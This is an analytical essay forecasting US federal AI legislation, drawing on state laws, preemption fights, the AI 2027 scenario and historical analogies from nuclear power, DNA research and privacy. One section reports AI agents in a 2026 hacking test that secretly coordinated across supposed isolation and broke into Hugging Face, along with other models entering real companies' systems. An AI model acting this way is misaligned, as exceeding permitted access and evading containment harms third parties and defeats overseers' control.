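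The researchers then traced four sets of debates over laws that passed.

| Law | What supporters stressed | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Transparency, after they gave up on bias | Public access to documents about the software | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019 and 2021, AI in hiring | Privacy at first, then racial bias | Notice and consent, then reports on applicants' race | Both parties, then some Republicans against |
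| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Insurers test their own systems and report | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several risks, including discrimination | A pause on new purchases by police and schools | Republicans divided |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set off a partisan fight: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who testifies, and which existing policy area the bill falls into. The two Colorado cases show the effect of witnesses. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and no academics took part. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it. Industry sometimes supports regulation. In Idaho, a trade association for bail insurers helped draft the law because software that recommended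 releasing defendants threatened its members' business.

The study suggests that both parties tend to accept notices and disclosure but split when a bill concerns racial discrimination or gives an agency strong powers. Colorado's retreat from its 2024 law on discrimination to notices and human review fits this pattern. But the study covered only enacted laws, so it could not show whether partisan fights kill bills, and its evidence ends before ChatGPT. The researchers expected fewer opportunities for agreement as AI companies learned to lobby and the parties took fixed positions. The fight in Congress over state AI laws has not followed that prediction neatly.

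### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Many of the laws at risk came from Republican states, and forty attorneys general from both parties objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and another Republican senator negotiated a five-year version, but she then withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A forecast based only on party seats would have been wrong, because Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House.

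Supporters failed again that autumn, when they tried to add an override to the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which set up the task force to challenge state laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to do so. According to the University of Turku brief, it is uncertain whether the order would survive a constitutional challenge. The brief also notes that the White House's March 2026 framework explicitly opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

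Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the next attempt, a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July it became the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In November Trahan published a revised version that lets states set rules stricter than the federal ones. Obernolte has not joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

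The proposed override of state laws shrank from ten years to five, then three, and has now disappeared from the main bills on advanced AI. Different people wrote these proposals, so the trend is weak evidence of what will come next. Congress has passed none of them, and a forecast that it would leave state laws alone would have been right every time. Trump's order remains in force, and lawmakers could bring back an override to win Republican votes.

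### What "AI 2027" expected governments to do

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known recent scenario of AI progress. It describes its forecast for 2025 and 2026 as "heavily informed by extrapolating straight lines" in computing, algorithms and test results. The scenario also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, a form of role play.

Governments do little in *AI 2027*'s chapters on 2026. The US Defense Department "quietly but significantly begins scaling up contracting" with the leading AI company, called OpenBrain in the scenario. China's leader "sets in motion the nationalization of Chinese AI research" in mid-2026 and gathers almost half of the country's AI computing around one company. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington. The chapters mention no new American AI law, no state legislature and no midterm election. Co-author Scott Alexander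 writes in *Introducing AI 2027*, his summary on Astral Codex Ten, that the US government starts paying attention "in early 2027". Even then, the president only adds security requirements to a defence contract.

The Defense Department expanded its contracts, starting earlier than in the scenario, with awards of up to $200 million each to four AI companies in the summer of 2025. China has not merged its AI companies, and Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The White House also acted sooner than in the scenario. By December 2026, its approach to new models amounted to approval before release, and it had told developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

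The scenario has no probabilities, so the table scores each claim as if it were a 70% forecast and compares it with a 90% forecast that nothing would change after April 2025.

| Claim about the end of 2026 | Correct? | Brier score, scenario | Brier score, status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department expands direct contracts | Yes | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| China starts to nationalise AI research | No | 0.49 | 0.01 |
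| No binding federal law on advanced AI | Yes, as of 4 December | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| White House does not yet control releases | No | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The scenario does better than the status quo forecast and slightly worse than a constant 50% forecast, which would score 0.25. Four claims are far too few to rank the methods, and two of them are things the scenario left out rather than predicted. The last row is the most instructive because the scenario tied government action to AI capabilities, but the White House acted early even though capabilities were behind the scenario's schedule for much of the period.

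Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario's technical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026 they estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) judged that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Of the 15 quantities graded in February, seven concerned computing power and none concerned government action, partly because the scenario's chapters on 2025 contain almost no politics.

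Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021 about the years to 2026, included more politics. In Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo accepts that he overestimated AI propaganda and was wrong to expect the internet to split into ideological camps. Nardo concludes that people who extrapolate well about technology have a poor record on politics, and that AI increasingly depends on politics. The record supports this, except that Kokotajlo also foresaw American restrictions on chip sales to China, which he expected in 2024 and which came in 2022.

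### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their own models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Birkland's condition for a focusing event is that organised groups are ready to use it. The break-in meets this condition because AI safety campaigners had been pressing for a law for years.

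Congress did pay attention to the break-in. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might soon introduce a bill. Five days later, Solender (2026) described in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* how Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate. Federal legislation was already on the agenda before the break-in, since Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft in June, so the break-in at most made lawmakers more willing to consider stronger measures.

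Its effect on President Trump is harder to establish. On 14 September, two months after the break-in, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". On 4 October he announced a task force on advanced AI called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November, around the time of the midterm elections, he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

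The break-in may have changed his mind, or the election may have. The "hoax" remark fits the second explanation better. A forecaster who considered the two equally likely, and thought such a remark had a 20% chance if the break-in changed his mind and a 60% chance if the election did, would lower the probability of the break-in explanation from 50% to 25%. Both may also have contributed, because the incidents gave his opponents something to campaign on.

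Voters seem to have cared more about other aspects of AI. The law firm WilmerHale's review of the midterms lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the campaign themes. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, judged that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout* (Linford, 2026) reports that voters approved about 38 of 44 ballot measures proposing limits on data centres, and that Goldman Sachs thought temporary bans could affect 45% of planned American capacity. A forecaster watching only Congress would have missed these limits, just as one watching only the California legislature in 2017 would have missed Mactaggart's privacy initiative.

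On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. The state did not need a new AI statute to sue. According to a headline in Linford (2026), *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, the suit concerns about 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its systems.

Events followed a similar order after Three Mile Island, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewrote its rules without waiting for Congress. In 2026, the first to act were also people who already had the power to, in the White House and a state attorney general's office. The accident mechanism correctly predicted the attention and the bills. It did not predict whether a statute would follow, and by 4 December none had.

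### Three federal bills

The MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator, and they differ mainly in what that regulator could demand. MONITOR would license new models, while FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to check developers.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would put government evaluators inside the companies, hold developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is also the only one with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. By the rule of thumb from the state legislatures, a bill with powers this strong should have been the least likely to attract one. Loss of control over AI may not yet be a partisan issue, which would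 make a bill on it easier for Republicans to support than one on discrimination.

Some companies are also asking for rules. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic wants Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help build their successors, and that OpenAI followed.

### A forecast to the end of 2028

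The question, as of 4 December 2026, is whether a federal statute that places enforceable duties on developers of the most advanced AI models will become law by 31 December 2028. Duties to submit to audits or report incidents would count, but an executive order, a voluntary agreement or a law that only funds research would not.

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and all three bills will have to be reintroduced then. The probabilities below are judgements, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

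| Step | Who can stop it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The House passes a bill | Committee chairs and the new Speaker | 75% |
| The Senate passes a bill | The majority leader, or 41 senators who refuse to end debate | 35% |
| Both agree on one text | Negotiators, above all over state laws | 70% |
| The president signs, or Congress overrides a veto | Trump, backed by just over a third of either chamber | 50% |

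Multiplying these gives 9%. The Senate is the hardest step because a bill there usually needs 60 votes. The dispute over state laws that stopped the privacy bills would return at the third step. Trump's signature has a 50% chance because he opposes "robust regulation", but his own officials already control releases.

The second route is to add the text to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, as supporters of the override tried to do in 2025. A president is reluctant to veto that bill over a single section. If the first route fails, a 12% chance of success by this one adds 0.91 × 0.12, or about 11 percentage points, for a total of 20%.

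The status quo forecast is that no such law will pass. Only 2.5% of AI bills in Congress since 2015 have become law, and general privacy bills have failed in every Congress since 2019. Several rival bills are more likely to produce a law than a single bill, so 5% is a reasonable estimate. A forecaster who extended the 2026 trend of stronger bills every few months might say 60%.

| Forecast | Score if a law passes | Score if none does |
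|---|---|---|
| Trend, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Actors and mechanisms, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Status quo, 5% | 0.90 | 0.003 |

The actor forecast has a better expected score than the status quo forecast only if the true chance is above 12.5%, the midpoint between them. If the true chance is above 40%, the trend forecast has a better expected score than the actor forecast. The estimate also depends on the wording of the question. If the question required a law that let the government block a model, 10% would be a better figure.

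A law could pass and still change little before 2029. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. If a president signed it in December 2027, those measures would begin in June 2029, under the next president. Companies could use the time in between to ask for a delay, as they did in Colorado and the EU.

The first sign to watch is whether developers hire auditors by the White House's deadline of 31 December 2026. If they do, and officials enforce the deadline, Congress will find it easier to write the practice into law, though it may also feel less need to. Another sign is who sponsors the bills in early 2027. The forecast would rise from 20% to 43% if Obernolte or another senior Republican joined a bill that leaves state laws in place, assuming this is three times as likely if a law is coming as if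 one is not. The text of the defence bill in the summer of 2027 will show whether anyone is using the second route.

The last sign would be that no Senate committee has approved a bill by the end of 2027. This might have a 20% chance if a law is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't, so it should lower the forecast to about 9%. The presidential campaign will take up much of 2028 and leave little floor time. A serious accident could reverse any of these changes, and the forecaster should then raise the probability of the Senate step first.

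## What the past cases share and where AI differs

Six of the dated tests in the earlier cases are yes-or-no questions that a forecaster could have answered from trends, actors or the status quo. In the questions about the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), modified crops and the AI Act, the trend was for existing arrangements to continue, so the trend and status quo forecasts are the same. The last row gives each method's average Brier score, where lower is better.

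| Question and test date | Trend | Actors and mechanisms | Status quo | Outcome | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the AEC lose one of its two roles by the end of 1977? (December 1972) | 5% | 50% | 5% | Yes | Actors |
| Will Congress regulate recombinant DNA research by the end of 1978? (April 1977) | 90% | 27% | 4% | No | Status quo |
| Will the EU, before 2000, begin a halt of at least two years in approving modified crops? (March 1996) | 5% | 14% | 5% | Yes | Actors |
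| Will the EU adopt the GDPR by the end of 2016? (January 2013) | 50% | 75% | 10% | Yes | Actors |
| Will Congress pass the privacy bill of 2022? (July 2022) | 60% | 14% | 4% | No | Status quo |
| Will the EU postpone the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems before they start? (August 2024) | 5% | 34% | 5% | Yes | Actors |
| Average Brier score | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.59 | | |

The actor forecasts have by far the best average score of the three methods, but guessing 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. The actor forecasts beat the other two mainly because they were cautious, while the others were each confidently wrong four times. All the probabilities are illustrative, and hindsight probably helped the actor forecasts most.

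The status quo forecast was closest on the two questions about bills already before Congress. In the EU, forecasters had a record of similar decisions to use on two occasions, and both times it would have been more accurate than the actor forecast. That record pointed to 80% for the GDPR and 40% for a postponement of the AI Act's duties.

### Four mechanisms and their failures

Opponents often succeed by taking a dispute to a new venue. American critics of nuclear reactors went to the courts and the states, European critics of genetically modified crops used national bans and pressured supermarkets, and Alastair Mactaggart used California's ballot. In France, however, opponents of nuclear power found no court or parliamentary vote that could stop the programme. The American dispute over recombinant DNA research reached city councils and Congress, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH)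 remained in charge.

An existing agency often shapes the next law, but it can push for or against one. Europe's data protection authorities blocked transfers of data until the Commission proposed a directive. NIH already supervised most DNA research, which made it easier for Congress not to pass a law. The AEC did not use its position to survive, and by 1973 it was asking to be split up. This is one of Elster's opposed pairs of mechanisms, so a forecaster has to ask whether an agency would gain from a new law, not only whether one exists.

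Organised objectors were active in every case, so their presence predicts little. They had the most effect when they threatened the finances or reputation of someone who could change course. American utilities began adding cooling towers because lawsuits cost more, and British supermarkets dropped genetically modified ingredients to protect their reputations. Tens of thousands of people protested at Creys-Malville in 1977 without halting the French nuclear programme. In Washington that year, the objectors who succeeded were scientists opposing a proposed law to regulate recombinant DNA research.

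Visible accidents are the least reliable of the four mechanisms. Congress broke up the AEC and NIH issued its guidelines without such an accident. European legislators passed stricter rules after the BSE scandal, the Snowden disclosures and the misuse of Grok to make sexual images, but each time the EU was already reconsidering or negotiating the relevant law. In the United States, regulators responded to the Browns Ferry fire, Three Mile Island and StarLink mostly by tightening their practice under existing powers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the White House and California's attorney general acted, but Congress had not by 4 December 2026. These seven events can't establish a rule, but they suggest that an accident strengthens a law that legislators are already reconsidering or negotiating, and otherwise prompts action by people who already have authority.

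### Knowing whether a mechanism carries over

Even if this pattern is right for reactors, crops and personal data, it may not hold for AI. Philosophers of science call this the problem of extrapolation. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains it with the main example from Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. Aflatoxins, which are poisons made by mould, cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. Nobody can ethically feed them to people in a trial, so researchers have to decide whether humans are more like rats or more like mice. To be certain, they would need to know what aflatoxins do in humans, but then they would not need the animal studies. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

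According to *Models and mechanisms*, a solution must work even though the two cases differ in relevant ways, and it must need only limited information about the new case. Steel proposes comparative process tracing, in which researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare only the stages at which the species are likely to differ. For example, mice, rats and humans all begin to break down aflatoxins in a similar way, but only mice then detoxify the products very effectively. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats are the better guide to humans without following the whole process in people.

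Sometimes comparing a single stage is enough. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains that some mechanisms have a bottleneck, a late stage through which any effect must pass. If exposure to the cause changes the bottleneck in both species, any differences at earlier stages were too small to block the effect.

Khosrowi doubts that this helps with predictions. The aflatoxin researchers had records of people who had been exposed and had developed cancer, and they wanted to know whether the exposure had caused the cancer. Forecasters usually face cases where neither the cause nor the effect has happened yet. For example, free bed nets may reduce malaria in one population, while people in another may use them for fishing. Until somebody hands out nets there, no data exist on how people will use them. Khosrowi suggests asking people what they would do, but warns that they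 may misjudge themselves or have reasons to mislead. The expert interviews behind the EU bargaining data serve a similar purpose in politics.

A mechanism can also operate in both cases and still produce different results. Falleti and Lynch (2009), in *Context and Causal Mechanisms in Political Analysis*, argue that an outcome depends on the interaction between a mechanism and its context. They borrow the example of gunpowder, which a spark sets off only if the air is dry enough and there is enough powder. Similarly, people tend to treat what others do as a sign of what is worth doing, which can start a bank run, spread a new drug among doctors or build a protest movement, depending on the context.

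Falleti and Lynch add that a context has layers that change at different speeds. A history of American reactor orders that starts with the 1979 accident will miss the slowdown in electricity demand, which began about five years earlier and did more to reduce orders.

The emphasis on context makes claims about mechanisms hard to refute, because a researcher can blame any failure on the context. Falleti and Lynch acknowledge that researchers could pick contextual factors to suit the result, and say they should use theory to specify beforehand which parts of the context matter. A forecaster can do this by writing the condition into the forecast. For example, "an accident leads to a new law if a bill is already moving" would be wrong if an accident happened while a bill was moving and no new law followed.

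### From an accident to a stricter rule

In the accident mechanism, a visible harm draws public attention, the attention brings the issue to a new venue, and that venue adopts a stricter rule. Steel's method requires a forecaster to look for the steps where AI is likely to differ from past cases. Since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, forecasters have been able to observe the early steps for AI, which reduces Khosrowi's difficulty.

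**The accident.** Harm from AI is often harder to see than a damaged reactor, which is in one place and soon known to the people who live near it. A biased hiring system leaves a statistical pattern that no single applicant can detect, and the public learned of several of the 2026 break-ins because the companies disclosed them. AI is also easier to copy. Food companies could recall products that contained StarLink, but nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Regulators could not shut down such a model after an accident, so they would be more likely to respond with controls on future releases or on chips.

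Regulation of AI increased without an accident to prompt it. A comparison of news coverage, internet searches and regulatory events for AI and nuclear energy from 2015 to 2025 found that regulatory events on AI rose from 0.15 to 1 a month after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the same period in which press coverage of AI was most favourable. Public searches predicted more positive coverage, but coverage did not predict searches. The tests could not show whether attention led to regulation or whether both rose as AI improved, and the regulatory events were coded by hand. Even so, a forecaster who expected no regulation of AI until something went wrong would have missed most of the increase.

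Critics of nuclear power spent years getting other institutions involved in an issue that one agency and one congressional committee controlled. State legislatures, courts, the White House and the EU are already involved in AI, so critics of AI have more places to press their case. AI companies can use the same venues, and they have plenty of money to do so.

Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* reports a common objection to comparing nuclear technology with AI, that governments held the dangerous nuclear technology in the 1950s while industry drives AI. This is true of weapons but much less so of power stations, since private utilities owned most American reactors and private manufacturers built them. The number of firms may matter more. A few developers build the most advanced models, and regulators can deal with them one by one, but the EU's high-risk rules, which it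 postponed, cover a great many companies that build or use AI for ordinary purposes.

Military rivalry could open or close the venues where regulation is decided. During the Cold War, the AEC both made nuclear weapons and promoted reactors, which helped keep decisions within a small group. Competition with China gives American officials a reason to spare AI companies from new duties and a reason to control what those companies release. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. For the same reason, security arguments can affect ordinary commercial products, whereas they seldom affected power stations.

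The Atomic Energy Commission employed many of the country's reactor experts, and NIH could call on the scientists who had invented the recombinant DNA techniques it was regulating. NIH issued full guidelines sixteen months after the Asilomar meeting. Much of the expertise on advanced AI, by contrast, is inside the companies. The EU relied on a code of practice for general-purpose models, and its standards bodies missed two deadlines for standards on high-risk systems. An accident could therefore produce a demand for stricter rules that regulators are not ready to write.

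The speed of AI development makes the shortage of expertise worse. Utilities took about a decade to build a reactor, so rules written in the 1970s could still change plants under construction. AI developers now release new models within months of one another, and ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* contrasts AI with the spindle of the first Industrial Revolution, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe.

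AI differs least from the earlier technologies at the last step in the chain, passing a law. Any federal statute, whether on reactors, DNA, privacy or AI, has to pass both chambers of Congress, which is the closest thing in politics to Steel's bottleneck. Pressure from the 2026 break-ins had reached sponsors by December, but neither chamber had passed a safety bill. The past failures of DNA and privacy bills are therefore better evidence about whether Congress will pass an AI law than the aftermath of any particular accident. The equivalent process in the EU, in which the Commission proposes a law and Parliament and the Council agree on it, succeeds far more often.

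### Analogies as forecasts

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are especially common. Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain's early years, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. These works repeatedly mention the same differences: AI is software and hard to inspect, private firms lead its development, it changes quickly, and governments do not share a view of the danger as they supposedly did after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the analogy is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides cautionary examples of failed approaches, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss.

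None of these uses is prediction, though some of the warnings imply a forecast, for example that governments will not soon create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. That forecast has been right so far, but so has the forecast that the status quo will continue. Hatz also reports the objection that there is only one nuclear history, so nobody can check which of its features mattered.

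Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people involved thought they couldn't stop it, and it took more than a decade after the war to set up the first international nuclear authority. If she is right, the lack of agreement about AI's dangers is a smaller difference between the two cases than it seems.

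*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The best model depends on the kind of AI. A broad international system like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes great resources to acquire, and relies on physical assets that officials can monitor. The light approach that governments took to the internet may suit AI with minimal risks, and the approach to genetic engineering may suit AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain.

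Vermeer treats US encryption controls as a warning. For about two decades, the government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Motivated users abroad obtained strong encryption anyway, and American software firms probably lost sales. To meet the export rules, companies also built weak encryption into their products, which left security holes that were still being discovered in 2023. A government that tried to stop the spread of model weights would face a similar problem, because weights, like encryption software, are easy to copy.

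These are recommendations and not forecasts, so nobody can score them for accuracy. To use them, a forecaster would first have to know which kind of AI will dominate, which is the extrapolator's circular problem again. The Brookings article, for example, assumed that research on human-like AI was not advancing at "the feared apocalyptic pace" when it advised governments to regulate the effects of AI and not the technology itself. That assumption is now out of date, and both the EU and California have put duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

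It is also unclear how much history helps. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues) describes a workshop that combined history with backcasting, in which participants start from a future they want and work backwards. It recommends that organisers of future workshops formally test whether the history added anything.

Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, describes four possible models for governing AI and makes predictions that can be checked. Aviation has strict, expert-led safety standards that national authorities enforce. Climate policy has shared goals, national targets and little enforcement. Organic food relies on labels and private auditors, and open-source software relies on the norms of its contributors. Schiff expected international AI governance to resemble climate policy in the near term, with some features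 of the other models, such as private auditing.

| Schiff's expectation | Position in early December 2026 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| International rules stay general, with weak enforcement | No international body can enforce rules on AI developers | Yes |
| American oversight stays divided among sectors and agencies | The White House in effect approves new models before release | No |
| The public's role stays mostly nominal | Voters approved about 38 of 44 ballot measures to limit data centres | No |
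| Rules concentrate on technical matters such as transparency and safety | Duties on developers in the EU and California mostly concern documentation, testing and safety | Yes |

Schiff gave no probabilities. If each expectation counts as a 70% forecast, the average Brier score is 0.29, and if each counts as a 90% forecast, it is 0.41. Both are worse than the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would have scored. The "no" answers are a little harsh, because Schiff noticed signs of consolidation in Washington and allowed that public interest could grow.

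The more serious problem is that all four forecasts expected existing arrangements to continue, so we can't tell from them whether the analogies improved on a status quo forecast. Schiff described the current state of AI governance and then chose the model that resembled it most. To get a new prediction from the climate analogy, a forecaster would have to ask what happened next in climate policy, where most countries missed their own targets and some left the agreements. Schiff included a major cyber incident in a list of events that could change the course of AI governance, and such an incident happened within months. But the list had no probabilities or dates, and it also included election disruption, economic collapse and military accidents.

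### Technologies that governments left alone

Reactors, modified crops and personal data all attracted strict rules somewhere, which is partly why researchers study them. Barbara Geddes, a political scientist, argued in 1990 that choosing cases by their outcome affects the answers researchers get. *Selecting cases for comparative sequential analysis* describes the accusation that case-study researchers were doing this, or "selecting on the dependent variable". Research on AI has the same problem. Vermeer chose the four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models, and Hatz's review left out works that made no recommendations for AI.

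Lightly regulated technologies followed a different course. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* gives social media as an example. In 2015, 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought that technology companies had a positive effect on the country. Opinion on regulation began to divide after the 2016 election. Most people came to agree that policymakers should do something, but the parties wanted opposite changes to the law that shields platforms from lawsuits. Democrats' proposals would probably have led platforms to remove more content, and Republicans' proposals to remove less. Social media had plenty of attention and a venue, but the process went no further.

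Even a death involving software may not lead to a new rule for developers. When an autonomous vehicle first killed a pedestrian in the United States, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel and not Uber, the company responsible for the car, although the car's software had failed to recognise that the victim was crossing the road. Companies settle most software disputes through licence agreements and private deals, so courts have had few chances to set a standard. A study of AI accidents that leaves out cases like this one will overstate the effect of accidents on regulation.

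The six dated tests are also a biased sample, because rules changed in four of them. Suppose a researcher adds cases in which nothing changes, and that the status quo forecaster gives change a 5% chance each time while the actor forecaster gives it 20%. Each new case then adds 0.0025 to the status quo forecaster's total score and 0.04 to the actor forecaster's, which reduces the actor forecaster's 1.94-point lead from the six tests by 0.0375. The status quo forecaster would be ahead after 52 such cases, when rules would have changed in 4 cases out of 58, or about 7%. A sample chosen without regard to outcomes could well favour the status quo forecast in Congress, where about 4% of bills become law, but it would not in the EU, where most of the Commission's proposals pass.

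### Forecasts that change what they predict

People respond to predictions, whereas aflatoxins have the same effect whether or not anybody predicts it. Falleti and Lynch mention the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. For example, companies that believe a forecast that the EU will postpone a duty could put off their preparations, and their lack of readiness would then become an argument for postponement.

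A forecast can also prompt people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. In the spring of 1977, most observers in Washington expected a law on DNA research, and that expectation probably gave scientists a stronger reason to organise against it. President Kennedy predicted that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer recounts that fear of such a spread led governments to negotiate controls, and only ten countries have ever acquired the weapons. Nobody can say how many would have done so without the controls, so Kennedy may have been right about what would happen if nobody acted.

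A forecaster who knows roughly how people will react to a forecast can adjust it for their reaction. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of passing if no forecast is published, and that chance falls by 5 percentage points for every 10 points in a widely read forecast, because opponents organise. If the published forecast is p, the true chance is 0.6 − 0.5p. Publishing 60% would lower the chance to 30%. A forecast of 40% would remain correct after publication, because it solves p = 0.6 − 0.5p. Its expected Brier score is 0.24, compared with 0.30 for publishing 60%.

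Sometimes any forecast becomes wrong once it is published. Suppose opponents of a bill organise only if the published forecast is above 50%, and that this lowers the bill's chance of passing from 70% to 20%. Publishing 70% makes the true figure 20%, and publishing 20% leaves it at 70%. The forecaster's best option is to publish 50%, which gives the reader no information. Few forecasts are influential enough for this to matter, and a forecaster who only wants to test a method can keep the forecasts private until the questions close.

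New rules can also change the conditions that made a comparison valid. Trott quotes Steel's account of a government irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. But landowners had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring labourers, and they had less reason to keep up the feasts and harvest bonuses that had secured workers. Someone relying on even a perfect understanding of the village before the project would have misjudged it afterwards.

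Computing thresholds could have a similar effect on AI. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which gives developers a reason to build strong models with less computation. If they succeed, the threshold will stop identifying the most dangerous models, partly because of the incentive it created.
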